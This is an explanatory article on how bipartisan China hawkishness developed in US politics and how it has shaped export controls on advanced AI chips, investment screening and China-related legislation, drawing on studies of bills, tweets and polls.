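# Bipartisan China hawkishness in US politics and its effect on technology and AI policy

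## Who makes US policy on China and technology

Since the mid-2010s, Republicans and Democrats in Washington have largely agreed that China is a rival the United States should constrain. This agreement has led to limits on selling advanced computer chips to China, new scrutiny of research ties and investment, and restrictions on Chinese apps and equipment. The outlook is usually called China hawkishness, the view that China is chiefly a rival or threat and that US policy should constrain it, even at some economic cost.

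People also use "hawkish" more loosely, to describe anyone who believes that China is a threat, that the United States should restrict trade with it, or that the United States should change or defeat the Chinese government. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others.

The belief that China is a threat has the widest support. Alex Wong, who became deputy national security adviser in 2025, wrote in the Reagan Foundation's *Competition with China* of a "near-consensus" that the relationship is competitive and in many respects adversarial. This agreement leaves most questions about trade open. *Mapping the China Debate* (Sitaraman 2020) describes "traditional hawks" who worry about China's military and politics but pay little attention to economics.

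Supporters of economic restrictions on China have different reasons for wanting them. Sitaraman, a law professor, distinguished "leverage hawks", who hope that joint pressure with allies will make China give up practices such as forced technology transfer, from "resilience hawks", who think those practices are permanent and want the United States to disentangle itself from China whatever China does. The two groups can vote for the same restriction for years but disagree when Beijing offers a concession in return for lifting it.

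In April 2024, Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, argued in *No Substitute for Victory* that the United States should win the competition with China instead of managing it. Critics read this as a call to overthrow the party. Pottinger and Gallagher replied in *What Does America Want from China?* that their aim "isn't the same as pursuing 'regime change'". They said Washington should stop doing things that strengthen the party and let the system's own weaknesses wear it down. The difference between the two aims is small, and many hawks want neither. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Obscurity By Design* (2025), which draws on more than thirty interviews with Republican officials, aides and analysts, found one camp that would accept a stable truce with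 China and another that thinks no lasting compromise is possible, though both might back the same tariff.

### Engagement, 1979 to about 2010

The United States and China established diplomatic relations in January 1979. For the next three decades, presidents of both parties followed a policy known as engagement, pursuing trade and contact in the hope that China would become more open and cooperative. A common enemy, the Soviet Union, made this easy in the 1980s. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989, Congress argued each year in the early 1990s over whether to renew China's normal, low-tariff trading status. A March 2019 commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, recalls that the liberal Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the conservative Republican Jesse Helms both wanted a much tougher line, but business lobbying eventually won out. Congress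 made the trading status permanent in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Medeiros (2023), in *The New Domestic Politics of U.S.-China Relations*, describes the following decade as quiet, with companies making money in China and Congress focused on terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Officials still hoped to shape China's behaviour. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, asked it to "work with us to sustain the international system that has enabled its success", while the United States maintained the forces and alliances to deter it if it refused. *After the Responsible Stakeholder, What?* (2019) credits this approach with cooperation on matters from piracy to climate change, but judges that it failed.

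Haenle (2012), in *The China Factor in the U.S. Presidential Election*, found that in almost every election since 1980 candidates had attacked the sitting president's China policy and then, once in office, continued much of it. Ronald Reagan accused Jimmy Carter of betraying Taiwan, then sold China's military torpedoes, radars and helicopters. Bill Clinton accused George H. W. Bush of "coddling dictators", tied China's trading status to human rights in 1993 and dropped the link a year later. George W. Bush called China a competitor in 2000 and, within a year, described relations as "candid, constructive, and cooperative". Barack Obama complained about China's currency in 2008 but never formally labelled the country a currency manipulator, which Mitt Romney promised in 2012 to do on his first day. That year, in GBH's *Candidates Criticize China, Presidents Show Caution*, Ted Galen Carpenter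 of the libertarian Cato Institute pointed to growing resentment over debt, the currency and the South China Sea. He guessed, four years before Donald Trump's election, that presidents might soon stop softening their positions once in office.

### The president, the Commerce Department and Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has delegated much of that power to the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. For technology, the main law delegating this power is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed in that year's defence bill as part of a larger package aimed at China. Export controls forbid selling or transferring goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence to do so. The act covers "dual-use"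 items, which have both civilian and military uses.

The most important feature of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 may be that it never expires. Earlier export control laws had end dates, and Congress often let them lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), presidents then kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, and the whole system ran that way from 1994 to 2018, apart from one ten-month gap. Since 2018, no president has had to declare an emergency or ask Congress for a renewal to keep the controls in place. The act is also the first export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as part of national security, which gives officials more grounds for imposing controls.

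The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls. It keeps the list of controlled items, rules on licence applications and investigates violations. The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal through a series of committees, the last made up of cabinet secretaries, and then to the president, who has no deadline for deciding.

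In 2019 only 0.4% of US exports by value needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods that year, approved about 85%, denied about 1%, and returned the rest without a decision. The low denial rate is weak evidence of leniency, since exporters who expect a denial tend not to apply.

The statute gives the president wide discretion. BIS can tighten or loosen a control by issuing a rule, without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 it loosened the control on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and began to consider applications to sell it to China case by case. Such applications had previously faced near-certain refusal. The president can also block foreign investments on security grounds, as Obama did in 2012 to stop a Chinese-backed firm from buying wind farms in Oregon. The emergency law that had kept export controls in force also allows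 a president to freeze or forbid most foreign transactions. Courts sometimes limit these powers, as when the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs.

Congress can take back the export-control powers it has delegated to the executive branch. One House bill, H.R. 6875, would bar licences to export certain chips to China unless Congress approved them by passing a law. But the president can veto such a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses, so Congress can delegate power much more easily than it can recover it from a president who wants to keep it. Congress can also hold hearings, demand reports and set BIS's budget.

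When Congress legislates on China, it often uses the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Members attach other measures to the NDAA because it nearly always passes. Chivvis and Miller (2023), in *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations*, found provisions in that year's House and Senate versions on Chinese films, electric vehicle supply chains and Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-sponsored language and culture centres at American universities.

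### What an Entity List entry does

BIS can restrict exports by item or by customer. Its main tool for restricting customers is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence. BIS began the list in 1997 to name buyers who might divert goods to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The list now covers activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests more generally.

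Suppose a company in Ohio sells vibration sensors to Lanhai Instruments, an invented Chinese maker of factory equipment. The sensors are ordinary, so the company ships them without a licence. Then US officials conclude that Lanhai has been passing some of them to a missile laboratory. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy votes to list Lanhai, and BIS publishes the entry.

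The Ohio company now needs a licence for every sensor it sends to Lanhai, and it will probably not get one, because the most common policy for listed organisations is a "presumption of denial". A distributor in Singapore that resells the same American sensors needs a licence too. The entry restricts only what goes to Lanhai, so the Ohio company may still buy Lanhai's machines. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) advise caution in any dealings with a listed organisation. Lanhai can ask to come off the list, but the restrictions stay in force while it waits. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

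In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added the National Time Service Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to its Entity List for acquiring American items to support China's military space activities and quantum technology. The bureau required a licence to supply the center with any item under the bureau's jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial.

A weakness of the Entity List is that it restricts companies by name. Under the November 2025 guidance, an entry did not automatically cover a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, and an entry does not follow a business that is sold. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which was listed in 2019 and sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which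 resumed working with American suppliers.

### Why advanced chips are the centre of it

An export control on a product that other countries also sell does little except drive customers away from American firms. Congress first told the government to take this "foreign availability" into account in 1969. Advanced AI chips are attractive to control partly because few companies can make them.

Advanced chips are also hard for AI developers to do without. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly, using an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and running the finished model also requires arithmetic of this kind. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they do thousands of calculations at once. To supply data fast enough, manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. A developer with fewer or slower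 chips can still build models, but training takes longer or uses more electricity, and the finished model can serve fewer people.

Nvidia is the largest designer of such chips, and its main American competitor in GPUs is AMD. Both outsource manufacturing, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese and American firms supply many of the other tools. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

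McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official who supports controls, told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are "one of the most powerful tools available" in the technological competition with China. US law strengthens these controls by covering some foreign-made goods. It applies to those with more than a small share of American content and, under rules that BIS has widened since 2020, to some that foreign factories make with American tools.

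US export controls on China also depend on other governments. During the Cold War, a committee of Western allies coordinated their export controls, and a member could block another's sale. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members and no such veto. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) calls the existing international system too slow and too rigid for the narrowly targeted controls the United States now places on China, and concludes that the success of those controls depends on whether allies can impose similar ones under their own laws.

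## How the two parties came to agree on China, 2010 to 2020

In 2010 the leaders of both parties still supported engagement with China, though some of their members complained about jobs, human rights or Taiwan. By the end of 2020 almost nobody with power over China policy in either party would defend engagement. The shift began with factory job losses, followed by complaints from American companies and then alarm about technology and military power.

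### Jobs lost to Chinese imports

Chinese products rose from 0.6% of US spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007, growing fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists had generally assumed that the harm would be spread thinly across American workers, because people who lost factory jobs would find work in other industries or towns. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) tested that assumption against local data.

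The economists divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, and used each zone's initial mix of industries to measure its exposure to Chinese imports. A zone full of toy or furniture factories was heavily exposed. But comparing imports with jobs could mislead, because Americans buy more from abroad when demand is strong. So the economists predicted each zone's exposure from what China was selling to other rich countries in the same years, which depends mostly on China's growing capacity to export.

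Autor and colleagues estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade cut the share of working-age people in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Imports per worker rose by $1,140 in the 1990s and, at a ten-year rate, by $1,839 from 2000 to 2007. That implies falls of 0.68 and 1.10 points, against actual falls of 2.07 and 2.00, so Chinese competition would account for 44% of the whole decline. In a more cautious estimate, they attributed only about half of the import growth to China's own supply, which lowers the 44% to 21%, or roughly 1.53 million jobs, 982,000 of them lost after 2000. Both figures depend on the assumption that other parts of the country did not gain the jobs that were lost, which the economists thought reasonable while the United States ran large trade deficits.

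*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that import competition from China stopped intensifying around 2010, but the most exposed places still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. About 86% of the lost factory employment turned into lower overall employment. Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote that few economists would treat this as a case for protection, since the country as a whole gained a little from the trade.

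Unions and left-wing Democrats had opposed trade with China since the 1990s, and Donald Trump's 2016 campaign brought the same complaint to Republican voters. Supporters of engagement with China could no longer promise that everyone would benefit. But the surge in Chinese imports had levelled off years before Washington changed its policy, so job losses alone cannot explain the timing of the change.

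### Companies and security officials lose patience, 2010 to 2016

Large American companies had protected engagement with China from its critics since the 1990s. Corporate lobbying was a major reason Bill Clinton dropped the human rights conditions on China's trading status in 1994. Ho-fung Hung, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, described in the Marxist Sociology Blog's *Disintegrating US-China Economic Symbiosis and the New Inter-Imperial Rivalry* (2020) how Beijing recruited lobbyists by promising AT&T a role in the Chinese telephone market and Caterpillar large sales of construction machines.

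Hung dates the end of this alliance to about 2010. After the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese state banks lent cheaply to state-owned manufacturers, which used the money to expand and undercut foreign rivals. Caterpillar's former joint-venture partners sold copies of its machines at much lower prices. One company whose lobbying Hung tracked had fought bills accusing China of currency manipulation but began to support them after 2010. Many others stopped lobbying on China's behalf. *From Complementarity to Rivalry*, by Carlos Aguiar de Medeiros and Nicholas Trebat, cites a 2010 letter to the White House in which nineteen business groups and companies called Chinese rules "an immediate danger to US companies".

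Security officials had their own reasons for concern. In 2012 China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims, ignoring an agreement that American diplomats had brokered. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen its records. They took background-check information on 21.5 million people, including details of their relatives, finances and foreign contacts, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect, but the Chinese government denied involvement.

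The theft of personnel records brought no major change in policy. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, which the theft appeared to be. But the theft gave many civil servants, soldiers and contractors a personal reason to regard China as hostile.

In May 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country's factories into ten advanced fields, including robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles and chips. It wanted Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and key materials by 2025. American job losses in the previous decade had been heaviest in industries such as clothing, toys and furniture. The new plan targeted industries in which American companies still led and on which the Pentagon relied, so people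 concerned about trade and people concerned about defence began to worry about the same industries.

By 2016 the mood inside the Obama administration was changing too. The sociologist David McCourt, who interviewed more than 100 China specialists, points to a speech that May by Defense Secretary Ashton Carter as an early sign of the later policy. McCourt (2020), in *The End of Engagement*, also notes that in 2015 the foreign policy scholars Robert Blackwill and Ashley Tellis had called for a strategy based on competition.

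### Trump's officials and Congress change the policy, 2017 and 2018

Congress requires presidents to publish a National Security Strategy, a general statement of foreign policy aims. In the 2015 edition, the Obama administration welcomed "the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China". In the December 2017 edition, Trump's officials listed China and Russia as "revisionist powers", according to the summary on Andrew Erickson's blog (2017). They also addressed the idea that trade and membership of international institutions would make rivals trustworthy, and wrote that "for the most part, this premise turned out to be false", as quoted in Brookings' *Was pre-Trump U.S. policy towards China based on false premises*.

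The strategy document gave officials permission to treat China openly as a rival, although it was not binding and Trump himself alternated between threatening Xi and praising him. McCourt found that military officers and FBI officials who had long seen China as a rival now felt free to say so.

Specialists outside the Trump administration agreed with much of its National Security Strategy. *Trump's NSS takes a harder line on China* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the administration was right to drop the assumption that engagement would transform China. Three months later Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked for the Obama administration and would later work for Joe Biden's, argued that American hopes of changing China had failed. Democratic foreign policy specialists were shifting toward a harder line well before the party's presidential candidates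 did.

The administration took its first large economic measure under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US trade representative (USTR) investigate unfair foreign practices and retaliate. USTR opened an investigation in August 2017 and published its findings on 22 March 2018. According to its *Section 301 Fact Sheet*, China pressured American companies to hand over technology through joint-venture rules and licensing reviews. USTR also found that Chinese officials set unfair terms for technology licences, directed purchases of foreign firms to acquire their technology, and supported hacking of US company networks. A government team estimated the harm to the US economy at $50 billion or more a year.

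Trump ordered three rounds of tariffs, which covered about $250 billion of Chinese goods by late September 2018. The US Trade Representative's report that led to the tariffs also mattered because it focused on forced technology transfer, which exporters, software companies and defence officials could all object to. Earlier presidents had complained mainly about China's currency, on which American industries disagreed.

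Trump had also told his officials to restrict Chinese investment. On 27 June 2018 he decided to rely on a bill in Congress to do so, the law firm Covington (2018) reported. The bill had begun in autumn 2016, when John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, asked an aide, David Hanke, to look for gaps in the government's review of foreign investment. Hanke (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, recalled that the executive branch did not embrace the idea at first, either at the end of Obama's presidency or at the start of Trump's. Dianne Feinstein became the lead Democratic sponsor in the Senate, and Denny Heck, another Democrat, introduced the House version with Robert Pittenger, a Republican.

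The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Congress put these reviews into law in 1988, largely out of concern about Japanese buyers. In early 2018, the committee could still review only deals that gave a foreigner control of a company. A Chinese investor could buy a small stake in a start-up, with a board seat or access to its technical information, without review. A Pentagon report of January 2018 found that Chinese investors had taken part in 10% to 16% of all venture capital deals from 2015 to 2017, many in fields such as artificial intelligence and robotics. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, passed later that year, let the committee review small stakes in sensitive companies.

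Cornyn also wanted the investment committee to review joint ventures abroad, through which American companies were transferring know-how to Chinese partners. Companies with large operations in China fought this provision until Congress removed it. In its place, Congress told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. The Senate had also voted to let the committee decide for itself which technologies were critical, but a late round of lobbying removed that power. Hanke regretted both changes, describing Commerce as far less concerned than other agencies about technology reaching China.

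The House passed its version of the investment bill 400–2. Congress then added the bill and the Export Control Reform Act to the defence bill for fiscal 2019, which passed the House 359–54 and the Senate 87–10. NPR (2018) reported that the ten senators opposed included Kamala Harris, Elizabeth Warren and Kirsten Gillibrand, all possible presidential candidates. Trump signed the bill on 13 August 2018. The 400–2 vote is better evidence of members' views on China than the final votes, which were on a bill with $716 billion of defence spending. Covington noted that the investment law did not expressly subject China to stricter review, but that its reference to "a country of special concern" seeking critical technology fitted virtually no other large investor.

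Congress and Trump disagreed in the same defence bill over ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. In April 2018 the Commerce Department had cut ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking the terms of a sanctions settlement. Trump then agreed to lift the ban in return for a fine and new management. The Senate voted to reverse his decision, but House and Senate negotiators removed that provision from the final bill over the objections of some senators (Nelson, 2018, *Senate joins House in passage of defense bill with CFIUS reforms*).

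On 4 October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence brought together the complaints about China in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) said that Americans had brought China into the World Trade Organization hoping its people would become freer, but that this hope had "gone unfulfilled". He described forced technology transfer, military bases in the South China Sea, censorship of Hollywood, pressure on universities and the imprisonment of as many as a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in the western region of Xinjiang. He defended the tariffs and warned that China was trying to dominate artificial intelligence. He also said that the Made in China 2025 plan aimed to control 90% of the world's most advanced industries, a claim that went well beyond the plan's own target for domestic components.

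Pence also accused Beijing of trying to remove Trump from office. This was the most partisan claim in the speech, and US intelligence agencies later concluded that China had not interfered in the 2020 election. The rest of the speech suited both parties better because it combined human rights, trade and defence in a single case against Beijing. In *Mike Pence Announces Cold War II*, a Hudson Institute fellow called the speech perhaps the biggest shift in US-China relations since Henry Kissinger's visit to Beijing in 1971. World Politics Review's *In Standoff With China, Trump Opts for Platitudes Over Policy* (2018) described Pence as partly catching up with events. This view has some merit, since most of the tariffs and new laws were already in place.

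### Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Covid, 2019 and 2020

While Trump negotiated a trade deal with China in 2019, his administration softened its public criticism of the country, even as it restricted sales to Huawei. Congress remained openly critical. During mass protests in Hong Kong against a plan to allow extraditions to mainland China, the House voted 417–1, and the Senate unanimously, for a law requiring the State Department to certify each year that the territory was still autonomous. Trump said that he stood with Hong Kong but also with Xi, and he signed the law that November.

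Votes on Xinjiang and Hong Kong also drew in Democrats who disliked Trump's tariffs and had little interest in semiconductors but had long cared about human rights in China. A bill to punish the officials responsible for the Xinjiang camps passed the House 413–1 in May 2020, and Trump signed it in June. That month he told an interviewer that he had held off on sanctions because he was in the middle of a trade deal. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, Congress passed the Hong Kong Autonomy Act, again with support from both parties.

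Most Democratic presidential candidates were still paying little attention to China. In May 2019 Biden told a crowd in Iowa that the Chinese were "not competition for us". Then Covid spread from Wuhan. By June 2020 it had killed more than 100,000 Americans. Chinese officials had meanwhile promoted an unfounded story that the US military had planted the virus in China. Trump, who had praised Xi's handling of the outbreak in January, now blamed China for the pandemic and Biden for decades of weakness towards China.

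Biden responded by accusing Trump of being weak on China. His campaign ran an advertisement in April 2020 claiming that Trump had "rolled over for the Chinese", and in August it described China's treatment of the Uyghurs as genocide. The Democratic platform that summer promised to confront China but rejected unilateral tariff wars and a new Cold War. For the first time since the opening to Beijing, both nominees promised a harder China policy than the one the sitting president had inherited.

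### Why it happened when it did

China's own conduct is the simplest explanation, and most hawks prefer it. It explains the content of the complaints well, since much of Pence's speech was about the Xinjiang camps, the artificial islands and Made in China 2025. It explains the timing less well, because engagement survived both China's seizure of Scarborough Shoal in 2012 and the old grievance over forced technology transfer. David Shambaugh, a political scientist, blames a combination of China's actions and American expectations, according to George Washington University's *Breaking the Engagement* (2025). A reviewer of his book, in the LSE USAPP blog's *Book Review* (2025), wondered whether China's new power would have caused the clash whatever Americans had expected. Perhaps so, but China's power grew gradually, and US policy changed mostly within two years.

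Hung argues that companies lost the will to defend engagement. This fits the start of the decade and helps explain why no lobby like the one of 1994 saved engagement in 2018. But the new laws came eight years after companies changed their minds, and companies were still lobbying in 2018. They got the joint-venture provision removed from Cornyn's bill. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups then backed the final version, partly because it came with the export control law. Business had stopped defending engagement as a general policy but still protected particular operations in China. Medeiros and Trebat agree with Hung that corporate interests were decisive. They also report the contrary view of Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, who think companies were too divided to drive the change and that each government was reacting to steps the other had taken to protect itself.

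For decades, candidates had attacked their opponents over China and then moderated in office, so the electoral reward for sounding tough cannot by itself explain why presidents stopped moderating. It better explains why the new policy lasted, because once both 2020 campaigns had promised toughness, anyone proposing a softer policy faced attack from both sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found moderates in Congress on the defensive, and one staffer described toughness on China as a proxy for how members saw America's role in the world.

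Robert Sutter, a specialist on US-China relations at George Washington University, gives Congress a central role in the turn against China. In Fulcrum's *Congress and America's Negative Turn Against China*, he argued that the shift began in late 2018, when senior Trump officials worked closely with majorities of both parties in Congress. When Trump later wavered, Sutter wrote, Congress acted as "ballast". His strongest evidence comes from The Diplomat's *5 Years of US Congress Hardening China Policy* (2023), where he found no swing in public opinion and no campaign by powerful interests behind the measures of 2018 and 2019. Many businesses and universities opposed them. Earlier bursts of congressional activity on China, such as the restrictions on Chinese immigration in the late nineteenth century, had followed public anger.

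American opinion of China was worsening before Covid. The Pew Research Center found that 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in spring 2019, up from 47% a year earlier. The laws of August 2018 came before the 2019 survey, and the tariffs, the speeches and the news coverage of both may have helped to turn the public against China. The pandemic then pushed unfavourable views above 70%.

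Accounts centred on Trump put the break earlier. According to a review of Shambaugh's book, republished by the history site Bunk, the administration was abandoning engagement as early as spring 2017. McCourt argues that Trump mattered mainly because he appointed advisers from outside the mainstream, such as Peter Navarro and Robert Lighthizer, and so cut the links between the government and the experts who had sustained engagement. Supporters of good relations with Beijing lost influence, whatever the merits of their arguments.

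The dates support parts of both accounts. Trump's officials opened the trade investigation and wrote the new strategy before Congress passed its laws. But Cornyn's staff began the work that led to the investment bill in autumn 2016, before Trump took office, and Cornyn introduced the bill in November 2017. On ZTE, Hong Kong and Xinjiang, many members of Congress wanted to go further than Trump did. Trump's election probably explains why the change was so sudden. Congress did more to make it outlast him, because a later president could withdraw the strategy but could not repeal the 2018 laws without Congress.

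### What Biden kept and what he changed

At his confirmation hearing in January 2021, Antony Blinken, Biden's nominee for secretary of state, said Trump had been right to take a tougher approach to China, though he disagreed with much of how Trump had done it. The Biden administration kept nearly all of Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods and the restrictions on Huawei. It did not return to the Pacific trade agreement that Obama had negotiated without China and Trump had abandoned. Medeiros and Trebat think Trump's success with voters hurt by trade had made such agreements politically impossible for a Democrat.

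Biden relied more on allies than Trump had, and in 2022 his administration added much broader controls on advanced chips. The Diplomat credits Biden and Congress with a 2021 infrastructure law worth more than $1 trillion and about $600 billion of spending on semiconductors, science and clean energy in 2022. Biden's Justice Department ended the China Initiative, Trump's programme of prosecutions over technology theft. Biden also sought talks with Beijing on "guard rails" to keep the rivalry from turning into a war, but he left most of the economic restrictions in place.

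## How far the agreement goes

Studies of bills, tweets, speeches and surveys have found that members of both parties describe China as a dangerous rival and that more bills to constrain it now win support from both sides. Commentators often cite the lopsided votes on Hong Kong and Xinjiang, and Joe Biden's decision to keep most of Donald Trump's restrictions, as proof of a bipartisan consensus. But the parties agree much less about trade, spending and the goals of China policy, and their voters have moved further apart since 2024.

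### Bills and votes

In *Why Polarization Won't Stop Washington's New Bipartisan Consensus on China*, the political scientists Carothers and Sun examined 638 China-related bills introduced in Congress between 2013 and the start of 2023. They identified those supported by at least 10% of each party's members in at least one chamber. The number of such bills rose sharply from 2019, and nearly all of them also had the support of 25% of each party.

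The newer bills also did more. A House resolution on Tibet from the 2015–16 session went little further than expressing concern and encouraging dialogue, while the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of 2020 imposed sanctions that block the property and visas of people responsible for abuses in Xinjiang. Hostility to Iran's government is also common in both parties, but after Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement in 2018, no bill requiring substantive action on Iran alone won the support of even 10% of both parties.

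This is good evidence that Congress acts differently on China than on other rivals. But the threshold for bipartisan support is low, since a bill can meet it with nine-tenths of one party opposed, and the vast majority of the 638 bills never became law. Counting the bills that attracted both parties also does little to explain why the rest did not.

*Speaking With One Voice*, a China Focus study, examines the cosponsors (members who formally sign on to a colleague's bill) of 422 China-related bills introduced in the House from 2005 to 2021, including many that never reached the floor. It excludes budget bills and counts a bill as bipartisan if at least 20% of its cosponsors came from the other party. Members often voted unanimously on the few China bills that reached the floor, but many of the others had cosponsors from only one party.

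Agreement varied widely among bills on the same broad subject. Ten of the 11 bills on the Uyghurs in Xinjiang were bipartisan by this measure, but only 12 of the 24 on Tibet were. Three of the four bills to help Taiwan regain observer status at the World Health Organization were bipartisan, compared with two of the six to resume relations with Taiwan. Of the 22 bills on Covid that Republicans introduced in the 2019–20 session, 19 had only Republican cosponsors. A resolution to set up a joint committee on China's handling of the virus attracted 82 Republicans and no Democrats. Sponsors far from the political centre also had more trouble finding partners in the other party, even on China.

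Floor votes probably overstate agreement, because party leaders choose which bills reach the floor and rarely bring up ones that would divide their own party. Cosponsorship probably understates it, since members can vote for a bill they didn't cosponsor. The House data also stop in early 2021, before Congress wrote its largest laws on competition with China.

Unanimous votes on symbolic measures can hide disagreement. The political scientist Rachel Myrick pointed out in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide* that members of Congress who disagree about punishing a foreign government may settle for a resolution condemning it, which can then pass unanimously. Votes on particular adversaries are also rare. Between 2000 and 2015 Congress held only 18 roll-call votes related to North Korea, while members made 4,468 speeches that discussed the country.

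### Tweets about China

Members of Congress tweet about China far more often than they vote on it. Researchers at the University of California San Diego's China Data Lab collected 831,331 tweets by members, 10,938 of them about China. In *Does Congress Come Together on China*, Yang, Doshay and colleagues scored each China tweet from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive) and compared the parties' averages by topic.

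The two parties' averages differed significantly on only two topics. On fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, Republicans praised Trump's work to get China to ban related chemicals, while Democrats focused on the danger to Americans. On federal budgets, Republicans wanted to keep money away from organisations with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, while Democrats wanted to spend more on American competitiveness. The Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing House Democrats, sounded much like other Democrats. Republicans were less uniform, with centrists fairly positive about exports and trade deals with China and the party's right wing negative.

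Yang and colleagues also hand-labelled "crossfire" tweets, in which members mentioned China mainly to attack domestic opponents. These made up 22.9% of tweets about China, compared with 18.0% of those about Iran and 10.1% of those about Canada. Republicans wrote most of them, often insinuating improper links between China and Biden's son, while Democrats used China to attack Trump. When members mentioned colleagues, about two-thirds of the mentions were of someone in their own party.

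A sentiment score measures only how harsh a tweet is, so a Republican who cites China in calling for a bigger navy and a Democrat who cites it in calling for research funding can get the same score. Tweets alone also cannot show senators' motives. Carothers and Sun read 3,860 tweets by 63 senators to work out why Congress had turned against China, and found references to stolen technology, Xinjiang and Beijing's global ambitions. But senators who mainly wanted to look tough to voters had reason to cite the same things.

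Yang and colleagues concluded that China had not brought the parties together on legislation, but Carothers and Sun have better evidence on that question because they counted bills. The tweets are stronger evidence that members of Congress who agree about the threat from China still find it useful to accuse each other of mishandling it.

### Whether a common threat unites the parties

The columnist David Brooks argued in 2019 that Americans would come together once they realised they faced a dangerous foreign enemy. Political scientists have long held similar theories, and many partly blame the collapse of the Soviet Union for the bitterness of American politics since the 1990s. Myrick tested the idea in three ways.

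She began with 71 security crises that 30 countries had triggered for the United States between 1873 and 2015. For each country and each session of Congress, she trained software to predict a speaker's party from the words in speeches about that country. Accuracy of 50% means the software does no better than chance because the parties talk alike, while 100% means their language is completely distinct. If crises united the parties, accuracy should fall when a crisis occurred.

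Crises reduced partisan language by only an estimated 0.04 to 0.2 standard deviations, and crises from the first half of the twentieth century accounted for the decline. In recent decades, many crises have coincided with more partisan language. Myrick also found in presidential approval polls that a crisis narrows the gap between the parties only briefly.

Her third test, in June 2019, concerned China directly. In it, 2,500 American adults read about threatening Chinese actions described in the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. She told half of them that the information came from nonpartisan experts and the other half that it came from the Trump administration. In Good Authority, a political science publication, Myrick wrote that Republicans and Democrats who were told it came from experts saw a similar level of threat. Among those told it came from the Trump administration,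 Republicans became much more likely to see China as a threat and Democrats doubted the report. Reading about China did not reduce either party's dislike of the other.

The study of crises does not refute Carothers and Sun, because its data end in 2015, before Washington turned against China, and because it covers short emergencies with a high chance of fighting, whereas the rivalry with China has built up over years. Carothers and Sun suggest that the parties unite only against adversaries that challenge American predominance, such as the Soviet Union or China, and not against lesser ones such as Iran. They drew this rule from a handful of cases whose outcomes they already knew, so it still needs to be tested. Myrick's experiment more clearly implies that voters' views of China may depend on which president is issuing the warning.

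### What voters think

American opinion of China has improved since 2023, though most Americans still view the country unfavourably. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports the latest Pew Research Center surveys. In March 2026, 27% of adults had a favourable view of China, up from 14% in 2023, and 71% had an unfavourable one. In January, 28% called China an enemy, down from 42% in 2024, and 60% called it a competitor.

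Democrats account for most of the recent rise in favourable views of China. The share of Democrats with a favourable view rose from 26% to 34% in a year, while the share of Republicans rose from 16% to 18%. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.) Over two years, however, the share calling China an enemy fell by about the same amount in both parties, from 28% to 14% among Democrats and from 59% to 44% among Republicans. Most of the Republican drop came in the year Trump returned to office.

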